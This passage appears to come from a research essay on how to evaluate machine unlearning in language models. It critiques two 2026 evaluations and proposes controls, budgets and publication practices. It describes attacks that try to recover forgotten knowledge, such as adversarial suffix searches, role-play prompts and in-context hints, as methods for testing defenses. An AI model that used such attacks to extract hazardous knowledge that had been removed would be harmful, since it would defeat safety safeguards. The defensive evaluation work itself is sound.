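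For the negative control, the evaluator could use the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Applying RMU to both gives two models with the same steering, but only the unfiltered one has knowledge to recover. Suppose a tuned prompt raises multiple-choice accuracy from 30% to 54% on the unfiltered model and from 30% to 46% on the filtered one. Two thirds of the unfiltered model's gain (16 of 24 points) would then have nothing to do with recalled knowledge.

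The evaluator would tune prompts on a few questions, test them on others and exclude any prompts that quote relevant text. The report should give the best prompt's result, the number of searches, the total computation and the type of access required. Releasing the RMU copies, both controls and the search code would let others repeat the test, although not all of this is safe to publish for hazardous subjects.

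### Two evaluations from August 2026

Recent work meets some of these requirements. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) proposes a method that makes a model uncertain about forget-set text, tests it with several attacks and compares it with other methods. The method raises the entropy of each next-token prediction to 70% of the maximum and then leaves that prediction alone. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates four existing methods, including RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), on 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors. The prompts come in eight styles, such as role play and sentence completion. A second language model writes them and rewrites those that fail.

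| Step | *BLADE* | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Names black-box and fine-tuning attackers, but also claims "erasure" | Behavioral claim, prompts only |
| Mechanism | Standard attacks | Prompts adapt to the model's answers, not to the method |
| Run-time randomness | None in the method | None in the methods |
| Attempts | One greedy answer per prompt | Retries, but no curve |
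| Seeds and settings | Five training seeds, one seed for the strongest attacks | One model, eight styles of prompt |
| Positive control | Other unlearning methods | Model without unlearning |
| Negative control | Retrained model in the main scores | None |
| Information supplied | Suffix search uses the correct answer | Prompt writer never trained on TOFU |
| Worst result and budget | Rates for each attack, with step counts | Rates for each style, not the best per question |
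| Release | Code and settings | Ten graded answers in full |

The strongest prompt attack in BLADE's evaluation searches for a 20-token suffix that makes the model give the correct answer. It runs for 200 steps on each of 25 questions. Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps as typical for this attack, and they don't consider it adaptive unless the evaluator has tailored it to the defense. The attack succeeded least often against BLADE on the smallest forget set, and BLADE did about as well as its closest competitor on the others. But even if the attack had failed on all 25 questions, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

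The attack worked better on most of the other methods, which shows that the code runs but not that the attack suits BLADE. BLADE's training loss reportedly has a gradient of exactly zero for tokens that are already uncertain enough, but the gradient needn't be zero for an attacker, who wants one particular answer. An attack built around BLADE would check whether the correct tokens still rank above the alternatives when every token has become unlikely, much as Hu and colleagues did for other methods.

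Using the correct answer in the search gives the attack extra help, which makes a failure more convincing but a success harder to interpret, because the suffix is long enough to spell out a short answer. Only running the same attack on a retrained model could show whether the answer came from the prompt.

BLADE's main score on TOFU can also reward a model for differing from the retrained model. It combines general usefulness with two measures of how badly the model reproduces the forgotten answers. On the smallest forget set, BLADE scored 0.808 and the retrained model 0.655. The retrained model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.166, while BLADE gave them 0.002. This large gap raises BLADE's score, even though it counts against a claim that the two models are alike.

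The same pattern appeared in a membership test, where BLADE's scores were consistently positive, which the benchmark normally treats as a sign of over-unlearning. The model still does well on retained material. That doesn't rule out over-unlearning, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that it means the forgetting must be clean.

The BLADE paper also acknowledges other limits. BLADE's resistance declines when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forgotten data, although that attack gives the model the answers. Switching off the small matrices that BLADE adds restores the original model. The paper lists this as a benefit, but it means a company using BLADE could still recover the forgotten data.

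Gupta and colleagues report much higher leakage. Averaged over the eight styles, the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time on NPO and 84.3% on RMU, compared with 87.5% on the model without unlearning. The 87.5% is a useful positive control, but without a negative control it is unclear how far 72.8% is from what a model without the knowledge would score. If a retrained model scored 60% under the same prompts and judge, NPO would have closed about half of the gap between the original and retrained models.

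A retrained model could plausibly score well above zero. In the paper's leading example, the leaked fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. In another, it is that he is male. The judge also counts any answer that scores above 0.2 out of 1, and one answer scored 0.739 despite listing his parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer.

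Gupta and colleagues checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. These ten suggest the evidence is better for some methods than for others. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which nobody could guess and the prompt didn't contain. The three RMU answers scored 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, all close to the threshold. By the human check, two revealed nothing and the third revealed part of an answer that the question suggested. RMU's high leakage rate could therefore be partly due to where the threshold lies, though three answers chosen to cover a range of cases can't settle this.

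The paper contrasts its attack results with the models' high "Forget Quality" scores, which reached 0.999 for one method. Forget Quality is the p-value from TOFU's truth-ratio test. With only 40 questions, that test has little power, so a high p-value was weak evidence of forgetting even before the attacks.

A separate test in seven other languages found leakage in only 2.95% of answers, and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese for any of the four methods. The test measured leakage by word overlap with a reference answer. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference was in English, overlap would be close to zero even if the models had retained the information. The results table doesn't include the model without unlearning, which would have shown whether the test could detect a leak.

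Attacks can also give the model too much information. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tests unlearned models on the same 40 TOFU questions. In one attack, the prompt gives two true question-answer pairs about the forgotten author before the test question. A model that has never encountered the author could infer some answers from those pairs, such as a nationality from a birthplace. The attack is a reasonable test of what a well-informed user could get out of the model, but testing what the model remembers requires a comparison with a retrained model that receives the same pairs.

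### Objections to the standard

Adaptive attacks often require only modest computation. A typical suffix search takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 passes through the model. Ten searches on each of three models, the unlearned model and the two controls, would take about 7.7 million passes. With seven-billion-parameter models and 100-token prompts, that is roughly 15 hours on one modern data-center GPU. The experiments for BLADE used about 450 GPU-hours.

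People's time is the larger expense, because someone has to understand the method, design an attack and check the answers. Releasing models and code reduces this work considerably. Carlini and colleagues mention that in the 2018 study of nine defenses, re-implementing the defenses took five times as much work as evaluating them. A developer who still can't afford a full test can make a narrower claim, for example that a specific set of prompts failed.

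Adaptive attacks are also hard to standardize. Researchers on adversarial examples tried to solve this with AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its appeal to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. A fixed suite makes results comparable, but it can be poorly suited to a new defense, as AutoAttack was to randomized ones. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, attacks from AutoAttack broke two defenses but still missed many of the planted examples.

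A standard for unlearning could specify the controls and the report format but let evaluators choose any attack that succeeds on the positive control and fails on the negative one. Readers could then compare results by attack budget. Developers might build a positive control that is too easy, so random prompts must do much worse on it than the attack does. A fixed suite of attacks would still be useful as a minimum that every method should pass.

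No set of attacks is complete, and a better one may appear after publication. Evaluators making a behavioral claim should therefore state which attacks they tried and with what budget, and revise the claim when new attacks succeed. They can still have good reasons to stop looking for stronger attacks. After lowering one defense's accuracy from 55% to 37%, Tramèr and colleagues argued that little further reduction was likely. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. A proof doesn't depend on which attacks were tried, but none yet covers the usual unlearning methods for large language models.

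When the unlearned knowledge is hazardous, the most difficult issue is whether to publish the attack. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attacks but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous, because people would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. That argument is weaker for a prompt that recovers hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies and the prompt would keep working on them.

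Most of the protocol doesn't require publishing such a prompt. Evaluators can develop the attack on harmless material, such as invented authors or a programming language, and release everything from that stage. They can then run it privately on the hazardous subject, publish only the success rates, control results and budgets, and share the prompts and answers with the developer and a few vetted evaluators. The private stage is necessary because facts learned in fine-tuning, like those in TOFU, may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Outsiders would have to take its results partly on trust, but they could use the published control results to judge whether the attack could find a leak.
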